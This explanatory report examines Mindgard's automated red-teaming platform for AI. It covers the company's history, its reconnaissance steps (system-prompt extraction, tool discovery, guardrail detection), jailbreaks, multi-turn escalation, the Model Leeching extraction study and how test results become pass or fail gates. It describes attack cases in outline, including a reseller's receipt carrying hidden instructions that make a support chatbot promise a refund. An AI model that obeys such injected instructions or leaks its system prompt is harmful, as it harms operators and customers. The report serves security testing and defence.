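# Mindgard's automated red-teaming and dynamic security testing platform for AI

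## What Mindgard sells, and what dynamic testing means for AI

Mindgard is a security company with headquarters in Boston and London. It sells software that attacks AI systems on behalf of the organisations that run them. A customer connects a model, a chatbot or an agent (an AI system that can take actions through connected tools), and the software sends it hostile inputs, examines the answers and reports which attacks worked. This is called red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In automated red teaming, software generates, sends and evaluates the attacks.

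Since at least December 2024, Mindgard has marketed its testing as Dynamic Application Security Testing for AI, or DAST-AI. The name comes from an older method of testing websites and other ordinary software. Security teams familiar with that method will use it to interpret Mindgard's results, so it matters how well the name fits.

### The company

Mindgard grew out of research at Lancaster University, where Peter Garraghan is a professor of computer science. Lancaster University's *SEAL Lab team* lists him as head of an AI security laboratory. Mindgard's *See Beyond the Prompt* dates the laboratory to 2016 and the company's commercial launch to 2022. Garraghan gives May 2022 as the official founding date in Entrepreneur UK's *Is AI Security the Next Frontier in Tech?*.

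Accounts differ on who founded Mindgard with Garraghan. When Lancaster University announced the first funding round, it named his colleague Neeraj Suri and Steve Street, then chief revenue and operating officer. The university's *Investment funding for Security Lancaster’s secure AI spinout Mindgard* omits Street, while *Mindgard*, a page by the investor IQ Capital, omits Suri. Vestbee's *Mindgard raises $30M Series A to scale AI security platform* (2026) names James Brear as Garraghan's co-founder, which cannot be right, since Brear joined as chief executive in October 2025.

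The best guide to who founded Mindgard is its entry in the official register, Companies House's *MINDGARD LTD*. Garraghan and Suri became directors on 20 May 2022, and Street on 15 May 2023. Suri left the board on 18 August 2023, the day a nominee of IQ Capital joined it. A list of directors cannot show whose idea the company was, but these dates are consistent with two academics, Garraghan and Suri, founding it and Street joining as an executive a year later and also taking the title of founder. Mindgard now calls only Garraghan its founder.

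Mindgard raised £3 million from IQ Capital and Lakestar in its first round, in 2023. Mindgard (2024) announced another $8 million in December 2024, led by .406 Ventures, and Mindgard (2026) announced $30 million more on 12 August 2026, led by Album VC. The company said then that its customers work in financial services, pharmaceuticals, gaming, digital services, semiconductors and healthcare, but did not name any. Brear remains chief executive. Mindgard's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents* lists Garraghan as chief science officer, Aaron Portnoy as chief product officer and Rich Smith as head of research.

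### Testing a system while it runs

Dynamic application security testing (DAST) tests a running application from outside by sending it inputs and observing its responses. A scanner might put malformed text into every form on a shopping site and look for signs that the text reached the database as a command. It needs an address to send requests to, but not access to the source code. In *Mindgard*, a Pulse 2.0 interview, Garraghan compared his product to an outside adversary probing for weak spots and said it tests the language model together with the components around it.

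The target of a test is a model, application or agent. It usually includes a system prompt, which gives the model the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. It often also has a guardrail, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model, and sometimes tools that let the model look up records or issue refunds. Dynamic testing is useful largely because a weakness can lie in the combination of these components, even when each works as its makers intended.

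Static testing, by contrast, inspects code or model files without running them. Many AI models are distributed in a Python file format called Pickle, and a Pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. Promptfoo's *Open Sourcing ModelAudit* describes a scanner that looks for such code without loading or executing the model. In Promptfoo's example, the scanner takes 0.29 seconds to find an instruction that would run an operating-system command. The paper *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a better scanner, reports that most scanners of this kind look only at which outside functions a file imports, and that they often label harmless models as malicious.

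Still, a file scanner can find malicious code hidden in a model file that no conversation with the model would reveal. It can't show whether a shop's chatbot will recite its system prompt to a customer who asks in the right way. The system prompt is not in the file, and nobody can work out the chatbot's reply by looking at billions of numerical weights, so a tester has to run the chatbot and ask.

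### What a test needs, and where the software runs

According to Mindgard's *Prerequisites*, the customer must supply a running instance of the model or application and an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. For tests run through Mindgard's website or its command-line client, the API must exchange JSON, a common text format for structured data, over HTTP. Customers whose systems work differently can write their own connection with a Python toolkit.

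Mindgard's *Testing via CLI* describes the remaining preparation, which mostly involves specifying formats. The tester gives the client the target's web address, a template that marks where the attack text goes in each request, and the location of the answer in the reply. The client can then send a harmless greeting to check the connection.

In the usual layout that Mindgard describes, the client or an always-on broker runs in the customer's own environment and exchanges messages with the target. Mindgard's hosted service devises the attacks, assesses whether they worked and aggregates the results. The target therefore doesn't need to be exposed to the public internet, but its answers, including any confidential material an attack extracts, have to reach Mindgard's service for assessment. That is presumably part of the appeal of the single-tenant and regional deployments that Mindgard also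 sells.

### From a fixed battery to reconnaissance

Mindgard currently divides the process into four steps, which it sets out in Mindgard's *Automated AI Red Teaming for AI Systems and Agents*:

1. Profile the system: how the model behaves, what guardrails surround it, and which tools and workflows it can reach.
2. Plan attack paths that suit the system's design and purpose.
3. Execute the attacks, either as single messages or as several steps that respond to what the target does.
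4. Fix the weaknesses and retest, then test again whenever the system changes.

If profiling reveals that a retailer's chatbot has a tool that issues refunds, the plan can target refunds, and the attacks can try to obtain one for an order that never existed. A general list of forbidden questions would not test that tool.

Profiling is the newest part. Mindgard announced it as Reconnaissance on 6 March 2026 in *The Missing First Step in AI Security Testing* (2026), which criticized all approaches on the market for sending thousands of prompts to a target in the hope that something would break. This criticism presumably applied to Mindgard's own approach too. Its client still has a command for this kind of run, which combines a prompt set (a list of unwanted requests) with attack techniques, which are reusable ways of presenting a request so that the target is more likely to misbehave.

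Mindgard runs a series of reconnaissance checks before that battery. Its *CLI Reference* lists nine, two of them labelled "prototype". Among other things, they try to detect a guardrail and identify the product behind it, extract the system prompt, list the target's tools, and find out which text encodings and output formats it can handle. In May 2026, however, Mindgard's *Reconnaissance Tools* still listed guardrail detection as the only check available. The documentation may have been out of date, or Mindgard may have announced the other checks before they were available.

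The check for tools shows how tentative this intelligence is. Mindgard's *Tool Discovery* describes a results page that lists the tools the target mentioned most often, with their parameters, and lets the tester read the exchanges in which they came up. A language model can make up a tool as fluently as it names a real one, so frequent mentions are evidence that a tool exists but don't prove it. The tester then adjusts later attacks to fit the results, so a person does the planning, whereas Mindgard's sales material describes software that plans for itself. The hosted product may automate more than the command-line instructions suggest.

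Mindgard promises that all this makes red teaming "orders of magnitude faster and cheaper", but it published no prompt counts, timings or comparison with a fixed battery alongside the promise. The reasoning is sensible enough, since attacks on tools that a chatbot does not have are wasted. But reconnaissance also uses requests. An optional mode that tries to get around guardrails while looking for tools or the system prompt sends roughly 100 to 150 extra. Reconnaissance can also be wrong. If the profile misses the refund tool, a plan based on it will too, while a broad and wasteful battery might have found the tool by chance.

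### The same request, sent twice

Suppose the retailer's system prompt contains an unpublished rule to offer 20% off to anyone who threatens to cancel an order. A tester asks the chatbot to repeat its instructions, and it declines. The tester sends exactly the same message again, and this time the chatbot explains when it may give discounts.

A language model typically picks each next word by a weighted draw among candidates, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A prompt that has failed several times may succeed on the next attempt, as the security firm NVISO points out in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026). Ordinary DAST seldom has this problem, because a form that passes hostile text to the database will normally do so every time.

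If the chatbot gives away the rule on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching the leak at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Ten attempts give a 65% chance, and it takes 29 to pass 95%. By default, Mindgard's client sends each prompt once, though the tester can raise the number. This default is a bigger problem in a retest than in a first test, where a run contains many prompts with related aims that act as partial repeats. A customer who has fixed nothing and retests by sending the one successful prompt once will get a clean result nine times out of ten.

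The test also has to detect the leak. When ordinary software fails a test, it often produces a fixed sign that a scanner can match, such as a database error or a crash. There are exceptions, such as an online shop that lets one customer read another's orders and returns a normal page. Both of the chatbot's replies arrive as well-formed text with no error code, so telling them apart means interpreting them, which Mindgard's service does automatically. Even a careful reading may not be enough, because a model can invent a plausible set of instructions. Confirming a leak requires comparing the reply with the real system prompt.

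A faulty connection can go unnoticed in the same way, because a chatbot that never properly received the test questions will look secure. Mindgard warns that a test may run even if the target cannot interpret the client's requests, and advises testers to look at individual results after the first run.

The developer of a leaky web form can fix it by rewriting the code that builds the database query, but the retailer has no equivalent code to rewrite. It can reword the system prompt, which might reduce the leak from one attempt in ten to one in a hundred. It can also add a guardrail, which might catch the rule when the chatbot quotes it but miss a paraphrase. Guardrails "do not remove the underlying attack path", as Mindgard writes in *AI Threat Detection & Response*. The dependable repair is to take the rule out of the system prompt and let ordinary code decide who gets a discount. That works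 for secrets and permissions, but not when the weakness is in what the model itself will write. In that case the retailer has nothing to take out, and it usually can't retrain a model that it rents from someone else.

The name DAST accurately describes the method, which tests a running system from the outside without needing its source code, but it is a poor guide to interpreting the results. When a web form passes a retest, that is good evidence that the developer has fixed the flaw. A chatbot can pass one retest and still leak on the next, so the customer needs many retests to estimate the leak rate reliably.

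### Other products, and the claim to be "first and only"

Mindgard now sells several things besides dynamic tests. Mindgard's *Attack-Led. Evidence-Backed. Enterprise Ready* lists a search for AI systems that an organisation does not know it has, which is inventory work. The company's runtime protection defends live systems by monitoring them, detecting malicious behaviour and responding automatically, and it launches no attacks of its own.

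Model-file scanning also falls outside the definition because it is static, but it is unclear whether Mindgard currently offers it. Mindgard's *Run-Time Model Scanning* covers tests on a connected model, which are DAST, and "offline" risk profiling from analytics and threat intelligence, which is not. *Run-Time Model Scanning* does not mention inspecting model files. Buyers worried about malicious code in downloaded models should ask whether "model scanning" checks for it. Other vendors cause similar confusion. Zeltser (2026) complains in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* that product categories overlap and that vendors name products after ambitions rather than capabilities.

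On 8 January 2025 Mindgard (2025) called its product "the first and only" DAST-AI solution designed for weaknesses that appear only at run time. Other companies now sell the same kind of product, so "only" holds just for the name DAST-AI, which is Mindgard's own label. On 25 March Lasso (2025) launched automated red teaming for applications built on language models. HCL Software, an established DAST vendor, has extended its AppScan product in the same direction. Its *DAST for LLM-augmented applications* covers end-to-end testing of such applications, and its *AppScan AI red teaming* describes "DAST-driven probes" of AI systems.

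The phrase appeared in an announcement that OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, had included Mindgard in a guide to AI security products. The wording is Mindgard's, but readers could easily have taken it for OWASP's verdict, especially when Mindgard (2025) repeated it two weeks later in a list of the areas for which OWASP had featured the company. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* states that the directory is not an endorsement and counts 39 entries under red teaming. OWASP also lists at least one other vendor, Noma Security, under the heading that covers static and dynamic testing.

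The claim to be first is harder to judge. Lasso's launch came after Mindgard's claim, so it doesn't settle whether an earlier tool already did the same job, and Mindgard did not compare its product with others to support the claim. Mindgard has since made a similar claim for Reconnaissance, again without a comparison. *Mindgard Unveils First Autonomous AI Security Platform for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a press release reposted by TechIntelPro, calls it an "industry's first."

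## The attack library and the threats it covers

Mindgard's attack library consists mostly of attack techniques and prompts, which the software pairs during a test. Mindgard says the technique is meant to make the prompt effective at demonstrating a security risk.

In an example from Mindgard's *Digging Deeper*, a target refused a plain question about the easiest way to cheat on US taxes, but answered when the software paired the same question with a jailbreak. These were two events. Mindgard's *MITRE Atlas™ Adviser* defines an event as one logged interaction with the target, which Mindgard either flags or clears.

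Ten techniques and 100 prompts make 1,000 pairings, so sending each pairing three times would make 3,000 events. The client runs in a "fast" mode by default and may send far fewer. Customers have to ask Mindgard to enable the "thorough" and "exhaustive" modes, which change the number of samples.

One technique, PromptAlignment, sends each prompt unchanged. This baseline shows whether a target answers harmful requests anyway or only when attacked. In a demonstration with 100 prompts about toxic language, Mindgard got 31 malicious outputs from the unchanged prompts and says that its other techniques greatly increased the number. Some of that increase would have come from repetition alone, since a prompt paired with nine techniques gets nine more chances to succeed. A fairer baseline would send the unchanged prompt as many times as the altered versions.

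### Conversations and prompt sets

Each attack in a single-turn test is one message, while in a multi-turn test the software converses with the target, adapting to its replies and using the prompt as its goal. Mindgard's client currently offers two multi-turn techniques, based on role play and gradual escalation. In one of Mindgard's demonstrations, the attack succeeded on the sixth turn.

The client's ordinary test command runs only single-turn attacks. To run multi-turn attacks, the tester has to use a separate command and state a goal. A customer who runs only the ordinary test therefore learns nothing about how well the chatbot resists an attacker who persists over several turns.

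Customers can use built-in prompt sets or write their own. Mindgard's *AI Safety Datasets* lists four public collections as sources for the built-in sets. The largest with a stated size has 33,416 annotated exchanges between people and language models, and another has about 12,662 prompts on cybersecurity. Mindgard sorts the material into five domains (harmful content, toxicity, business risk, cybersecurity and information disorder) and 24 narrower categories, 11 of which concern help with cyberattacks.

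These sets mostly test whether a model will write something that almost any organisation would object to. They can't cover rules specific to one organisation, such as a retailer's refund policy. To test those, the customer can supply a file of 3 to 1,000 prompts, and the software then applies its techniques to those prompts alone.

The client can also generate prompts from a description of the rule at stake, as Mindgard's *Generating Custom Datasets* explains. Mindgard's example is a car dealer who doesn't want customers to trick a chatbot into giving away cars. Someone should read the generated prompts before using them, because most of those in the published sample express curiosity about how other buyers got free cars or discounts. A chatbot could answer these without giving away a car, so the dealer would still need prompts that ask for one.

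### What "thousands" counts

Mindgard advertises the largest library of AI attacks, covering "thousands of unique AI attack scenarios", but its public list is much shorter. Mindgard's *Running a subset of attacks* has a table of ten: five jailbreaks, two attacks in a category called "violation", one prompt injection, and two that test whether the target's output could cause trouble in the software that receives it. The example commands below the table include four attacks that are missing from it. With the two multi-turn techniques, that makes 16 named attacks.

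The prompts could easily account for the difference. Mindgard says it has organised tens of thousands of them, so pairing even one technique with each prompt could produce tens of thousands of combinations. Mindgard doesn't define "scenario" in the advertisement, so the word could mean one of these pairings or just a prompt. Mindgard could also have many more techniques that it doesn't list publicly.

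If the claim counts pairings of a disguise with a request, it is plausible, but buyers can infer little about coverage from it. A guardrail that recognises a disguise may block it regardless of the request inside, in which case a thousand pairings using that disguise would all produce the same finding. Buyers would learn more from the number of distinct techniques and how recently Mindgard added them.

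Mindgard says in *AI Attack Library* that the library comes from more than a decade of research at Lancaster University and that PhD researchers keep expanding it. Much of the public part comes from elsewhere. On the client's download page, Mindgard credits four outside works as inspiration for some of its tests, including the 2024 paper by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan that introduced the gradual-escalation technique. The named prompt collections are also public. Security testers routinely reuse published attacks because real attackers can read the same papers. The commercial library may well contain original work that Mindgard keeps private. The laboratory has also studied weaknesses in guardrails, and IT Brief UK reports that Mindgard presents its testing as a way to replace vendors' claims with independent analysis.

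### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its own safety rules, such as a rule against helping with fraud. A prompt injection is an input that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that people often use the terms as synonyms, although the techniques differ. It also distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the application, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in material the application reads, such as a web page.

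The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what they violate. Its index for generative AI lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, with separate entries for indirect prompt injection under the first three. Jailbreaks have no entry. They would presumably fall under misuse, where prompt injection is the only attack listed, so the NIST index distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection less sharply than IBM does.

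Mindgard's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection differs from the usual one. Its *Overview* of jailbreaks covers any technique for bypassing a model's safety measures and ethical guidelines, but describes their goal more broadly as output that violates safety protocols or departs from the model's intended purpose. Its *Overview* of prompt injection defines it as "obfuscating or masking prompts that could contain malicious instructions". This definition depends on whether the prompt is disguised, rather than on the usual criterion of whose instructions the application follows.

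Mindgard's example of a jailbreak shows the effect of these choices. A company has told its support chatbot not to discuss refunds and to send such requests to a human agent. With carefully worded prompts, a user gets the chatbot to promise a refund on an expensive purchase. This fits Mindgard's broad account of a jailbreak because the chatbot has departed from its purpose. But the model has no safety rule against refunds and would offer them if its operator told it to. The user has overridden the operator's instructions, which is usually called direct prompt injection, whereas getting the same chatbot to explain credit card fraud would be a jailbreak in the usual sense.

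Suppose the chatbot also reads documents that customers attach. A dishonest reseller adds a line to its receipts instructing any AI assistant to confirm a full refund. An unsuspecting customer attaches one of these receipts and asks when a parcel will arrive, and the chatbot promises a refund. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker never messages the chatbot, and a guardrail that checks only the customer's message would miss it.

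Under Mindgard's definition, the line in the receipt would count as prompt injection only if the reseller had disguised it. The one prompt injection in the public table of attacks disguises the request by encoding it. A customer who sees no flagged events in that category may therefore have learned only that the target resists one kind of encoded request.

Mindgard does recognise elsewhere that attacks can arrive through documents. Its documentation describes a loan application with encoded instructions hidden in it, and Mindgard's *Prompt Injection in LLMs* includes retrieved documents and tool output among the places where injected instructions can enter. Mindgard also lists applications that retrieve documents among the targets of its prompt injection tests. The hosted product may therefore cover cases like the receipt, but a buyer whose chatbot reads documents should ask for a test that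 hides the attack in a document.

Mindgard warns that a chatbot's promise of a refund could be legally binding. Mindgard's *AI Under Attack* cites Air Canada, which lost a case over wrong advice its chatbot gave a customer. The case shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people even when nobody has attacked it.

### Reading the instructions and copying the model

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it and learning from its answers. It is easily confused with system prompt extraction, which Mindgard's client attempts during reconnaissance.

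If the retailer's chatbot recites its whole system prompt, the attacker gets everything the retailer wrote there, including its unpublished discount rule. The attacker can give that prompt to another model, but the resulting chatbot will be only as capable as that model. Someone who copies the chatbot's abilities may never see the system prompt. The two attacks can also harm different companies, because the retailer owns the system prompt but the model often belongs to the company that rents it out.

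Vassilev and colleagues' index lists prompt extraction under generative AI and model extraction under predictive AI, which covers systems such as classifiers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the two, but notes that either can help an attacker design more targeted attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "model extraction" more loosely, to include the recovery of training data and some attacks on prompts. Mindgard's download page lists "Extraction" among the threats covered but doesn't specify what is extracted, so it could mean any of these.

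### Model Leeching, from 2023 to 2026

Model extraction is the threat that most directly connects the laboratory to the company. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues, including Garraghan and Suri, copied one skill of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading model.

The attack had four stages:

1. Design a prompt that gets the target to perform the task in a consistent format.
2. Send it a large number of questions and collect the answers.
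3. Train a much smaller model on those answers.
4. Use the small model to practise attacks before launching them against the original.

The task was to answer questions about short passages of text. From about 100,000 questions in a public dataset, the researchers obtained 83,335 usable answers in 48 hours for $50. They estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600. The best copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time.

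That 73% overstates how much the copying achieved, because two models that are good at reading comprehension will often both give the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained the same kinds of small model on the dataset's original answers instead of ChatGPT's. The copies matched ChatGPT more often than these models did, but by at most about 10 percentage points.

Mindgard later wrote that the copy "outperformed ChatGPT in the target task". The copy scored 75% and ChatGPT 74% on exact answers, and both scored 87% on a measure that gives partial credit. Mindgard also described the result as extracting "critical components" of the model. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates attacks that copy a model's behaviour from attacks that recover components such as its weights, and puts Model Leeching in the first group.

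The researchers added misleading sentences to the passages, tried them on the copy, and sent the most successful ones to ChatGPT. Testing on the copy first increased the attack's success by 11%, from a starting rate of 26%. A thief can therefore use a copy to prepare attacks on the original model, even if the copy is too narrow to sell.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared Model Leeching with five other extraction attacks. Each attack had 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used the answers to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Model Leeching's copy averaged 61.05% on six tests of ability, close to the best result of 61.12%. But of the six attacks, it produced the copy whose open-ended answers least resembled the original model's, with a fidelity score of 0.073 compared with 0.349 for the best attack.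 A score of zero is roughly the resemblance between unrelated texts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because Model Leeching keeps only the answer from each response, so the copy can learn to solve a problem without learning to write like the original. When the researchers raised the budget from 1,000 queries to 10,000, the copy's accuracy fell, more sharply than with the other three attacks they tested at that size. The 61% also needs careful interpretation, because the small model was already a capable assistant before any copying and the main comparison does not include its original score.

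The benchmark also covered ten defences, whose success varied with the attack. Two detectors of suspicious queries detected an attack that generates its own templates and follow-up questions, but largely missed one that drew questions from a fixed pool. Liu and colleagues discuss the defences against other attacks, so it is unclear how well the defences would stop Model Leeching, though its use of templates might make it easier to detect.

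### Does Mindgard test for model extraction?

The threat is current, since US developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is also how Model Leeching works. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

These accusations are about copying general abilities from the leading developers. A retailer that rents its model has less to lose, but a bank that has trained a model on its own records could have a valuable skill copied by a much smaller operation. According to RAND's *Model Extraction*, these attacks are relatively easy when the owner has no safeguards such as access controls or query limits.

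Mindgard's website lists model extraction among the weaknesses that AI red teaming can identify. The test coverage table on the same page omits it, although Mindgard describes that table as representative, not complete. The command reference has commands for extracting system prompts and tool lists, but none for copying a model. The public table of ten attacks does not include a model extraction attack either.

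Mindgard's usual method would also be poorly suited to testing for model extraction, because it looks for individual exchanges in which the target did something wrong, and in extraction every exchange can be acceptable on its own. Birch and colleagues, for example, sent ordinary reading-comprehension questions that were all fine to answer. To test for this threat, Mindgard would have to train a copy and measure how good it was, or check whether the service detects and limits a user who sends 100,000 similar questions.

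There is therefore no public evidence that the standard tests cover model extraction. Mindgard may test for it in its expert-led work, so a customer with a valuable model should ask. In a later article about Model Leeching, Mindgard advised owners to test which of their systems' tasks are easiest to copy.

### Image classifiers

Mindgard has also tested models that sort images into categories. Its *AI Red Teaming for Image Models*, updated in January 2025, describes evasion attacks, which make small changes to a picture until the model mislabels it. The free version offered two such attacks, one sending more than 300 altered images and the other more than 3,000. They produced risk scores of 80% and 100% against a model that reads handwritten digits. These results are easier to check than a chatbot's answers because each picture has a known correct label.

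Mindgard said then that its enterprise product offered more attacks and covered other kinds of image model. The current command reference describes tests of language models and the applications that use them, and has no options for image datasets or labels. Customers with image models should confirm that Mindgard still tests them.

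## How a test becomes a pass or a fail

A customer can start a Mindgard test by hand or from a CI/CD pipeline, the series of automated steps that build, test and release software whenever its code changes. Each check in the pipeline ends by returning a number called an exit code. Zero means the check passed, and any other number means it failed, which can stop the release. Mindgard's client therefore has to reduce hundreds of exchanges with a chatbot to a single number.

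### One run through a pipeline

Suppose the retailer rewrites its chatbot's system prompt to sound friendlier about refunds. Mindgard (2025) describes a template for GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A run based on it would go like this:

1. A developer submits the change, which triggers the workflow.
2. The workflow fetches the code and the test configuration.
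3. It installs the latest Mindgard client.
4. The client sends the attacks, and Mindgard's service classifies the responses.
5. The client compares the share of flagged events (exchanges that Mindgard classifies as successful attacks) with the retailer's risk threshold, and returns an exit code.

The retailer has to start the rewritten chatbot on a test server before these steps, or the client will attack the old version. If the target accepts a system prompt with each request, the client can instead send the new prompt along with the attacks.

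The same arrangement works for MLOps, the equivalent practices for building, deploying and maintaining machine-learning models. Mindgard suggests retesting after changing the prompt, training the model further, or changing the documents it retrieves. It groups results for the same target, so a team can compare two system prompts or review earlier runs. In an illustration in Mindgard's *ai risk remediation*, the measured risk rises with a weaker system prompt and falls with an improved one.

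If a retailer rents its model, the model's owner may update it without any change to the retailer's code. A workflow that runs only when the code changes would miss the update. GitHub workflows can also run on a schedule, which would catch it eventually.

Mindgard advises customers to run the test without blocking releases at first, establish the usual ratio of flagged events, and then make the pipeline fail when a run exceeds that baseline. This is sensible, since a team that blocks releases from the first day may find that its existing chatbot can't pass.

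Customers who want a different rule can set the client to output its results as JSON, then write their own check for those results. They can also use the output of one test to choose the next, for example by running a fast test to find a technique that works and then a longer one in the same area.

Mindgard can use webhooks, which are automatic messages between services, to send each attack's result to a ticketing system or to the software that collects a security team's alerts. In Mindgard's example, the ticketing system Jira opens a ticket only if more than 50% of an attack's events are flagged. Customers have to ask Mindgard to enable webhooks.

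### How a response gets its flag

Mindgard uses "many techniques" to decide whether an attack succeeded, but describes only some of them. It publishes four built-in checks, which it calls observations, and three of them mainly detect faults in the test:

- The target's reply repeats the attack text. Mindgard's *Input In Output* warns that this can cause misclassification, because the service may be judging Mindgard's own words.
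- The reply is empty. According to Mindgard's *empty output*, one possible cause is a limit on length, since some attacks are very long.
- Communication fails, in which case nobody can assess the event, as Mindgard's *llm error* explains.

Mindgard's *Decode* describes the fourth observation, which is that the target revealed the content of an encoded prompt. This may indicate a weakness, but a chatbot could also decode a request in order to refuse it.

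Mindgard does not explain whether events that end in errors count toward the total when it calculates the share of flagged events. If 40 of 100 events end in errors and Mindgard flags 30 of the other 60, the share is 30% with the errors included and 50% without them. A slow chatbot could cause such errors, because Mindgard requires a reply within 60 seconds.

Customers can add or remove flags with their own rules, called policies. One kind of policy removes the flag from any response that matches a text pattern. In Mindgard's example, *Regex Refusal*, the pattern matches the word "BLOCKED" anywhere in a response. A guardrail might return that word when it stops an attack. But if a guardrail cut off a reply halfway through a leak and then added "BLOCKED", this policy would wrongly remove the flag.

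The other kind uses a judge, a language model that decides whether a response breaks a stated rule. Mindgard's *Policy Violation* gives the example of a rule against recommending or discussing competitors. A text pattern could find a competitor's name, but it would miss a recommendation that describes the competitor without naming it. But the judge's advantage depends on the information it is given. If a retailer's rule forbids promising refunds for orders that don't exist, a judge that reads only the chatbot's reply can't determine whether an order exists.

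Mindgard applies policies to stored responses, so a customer can rescore an old run without repeating it. Mindgard's *Introducing Policy* (2025) reports that the company applied a strict new policy to a batch of responses from OpenAI and "immediately saw risk scores spike". The model had refused the harmful requests, but the policy required brief refusals and the model had lectured or offered alternatives. Mindgard argues that wordy refusals can give information away, which may be true, but the model had not become less safe between the two scores. Scores from different runs are comparable only if the same policy is applied to both.

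It is also unclear whether a custom policy affects the exit code. Mindgard applies policies after collecting the responses, through its website or API, and the client's command reference lists no option for choosing one. A retailer could write its own refund policy and still have a gate that uses Mindgard's default. The retailer could check this with a response that only its own policy would flag.

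Mindgard says its classification "is not and cannot be 100% accurate". A user who spots a wrong or missing flag can tag the event, which amends the result and reports the error to Mindgard. This works better for false alarms than for missed attacks, because people have a reason to read flagged events but few will read hundreds of cleared ones. Corrections will therefore tend to lower the score, and they usually come after the pipeline has acted on the original score.

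### Two readings of one threshold

Suppose a run uses five techniques with 20 events each. Mindgard flags 12 events for the first technique and two for each of the others. The first technique has a flag rate of 60%, but the rate for the whole run is 20%, or 20 flags in 100 events. With a risk threshold of 50, the run fails if the threshold applies to each technique and passes if it applies to the total.

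Mindgard describes the threshold in both ways, and in two others that are hard to interpret:

| Where the wording appears | Wording | What the threshold applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard's workflow guide, on gating | "if any attack technique tested shows over 50% flagged events" | Each technique |
| The same guide, further down | "total ratio of flagged events across the test" | The whole run |
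| Mindgard's article on the GitHub template | "if any attack type exceeds your defined threshold of flagged events" | Each technique |
| Mindgard's download page for the client | "flagged event to total event ratio is >= the threshold" | The whole run |
| Mindgard's command reference | "percentage of tests that must pass" | Unclear |
| Mindgard's code repository | "if any test results in a risk score over 50" | Unclear |

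Both statements remain in the workflow guide, and Mindgard does not appear to have published a correction.

The threshold probably applies to the whole run. The download page gives the most exact definition and accompanies a recent version of the client. PyPI, the public index that hosts the client, dates its last listed release to 22 April 2026. As an alternative to the built-in threshold, the workflow guide explains how to extract techniques with at least 50% flagged events from the JSON output. Customers would hardly need this if the threshold already applied to each technique separately. The wording in the code repository may be left over from an older version, since it appears beside instructions for image classifiers that the current command reference lacks.

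The command reference creates a different danger, because a customer who chose a high threshold to be careful could end up with almost no gate. Its statement that a percentage of tests "must pass" makes 90 look like a strict setting, but according to the next sentence, results above the number fail. On the other descriptions, a threshold of 90 would therefore pass a chatbot that gave in to 89% of the attacks.

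A customer can avoid the ambiguity by calculating the ratios itself from Mindgard's *get test*, whose results format includes total and flagged events for each attack and for the whole test. Per-attack ratios also help because the whole-run ratio falls when a test includes more attacks that don't work. If Mindgard added five techniques to the example and none of them succeeded, the whole-run ratio would drop from 20% to 10%, although the chatbot would be just as vulnerable.

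Neither ratio accounts for how much harm an attack could do. One fraudulent refund among 100 events is 1%, and so is one rude word. The retailer may want a single flagged refund to fail the release, and it can do that by running a separate refund test and checking that the number of flagged events is zero. Setting the risk threshold to 0 might not work, because as the download page words the rule, a run with no flags would also fail, since zero equals the threshold.

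### Small samples

By default, the client generates 15 prompts for a custom test and sends each one once, so a test with a single technique produces 15 events. If these are independent trials with the same chance of success, and Mindgard correctly flags none of them, the retailer can rule out only success rates above about 18% at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 18%, 15 trials would still produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The retailer would need 299 trials without a success to bring that limit below 1%.

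Even 18% is optimistic, because 15 prompts generated from one description are likely to resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) develops formulas for evaluations of rare failures, and distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't. More trials would tighten the retailer's 18% limit, but they wouldn't reveal a weakness to a kind of request missing from the prompt set.

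Chance also complicates Mindgard's advice on baselines. Suppose each of 100 events independently has a 20% chance of being flagged, and the retailer sets its gate at the 20% it saw in the first run. The next run will exceed 20 flags about 44% of the time even if nothing has changed. The retailer could instead fail runs with 30 or more flags, which would cut false alarms to about 1%. But if a bad change raised the true rate from 20% to 30%, this gate would miss it nearly half the time. More events would help with both problems, but tests would take longer and send more requests to the chatbot.

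### Errors in the flags

The calculations so far assume that every flag is right. Suppose instead that 2% of a chatbot's responses are violations, and that the judge flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. Out of 10,000 responses, 200 are violations, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless responses. Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

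The figure is low mostly because violations are rare. If 60% of responses were violations, the same judge would be right about 96% of its flags. So false alarms matter most for a well-defended chatbot, where the customer may spend more time reviewing harmless responses than real failures.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship between the true rate and the rate that a judge reports. If θ is the true rate of violations, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the reported rate p is:

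p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

In the illustration, p is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. A tester who knows s and f can calculate the true rate as θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

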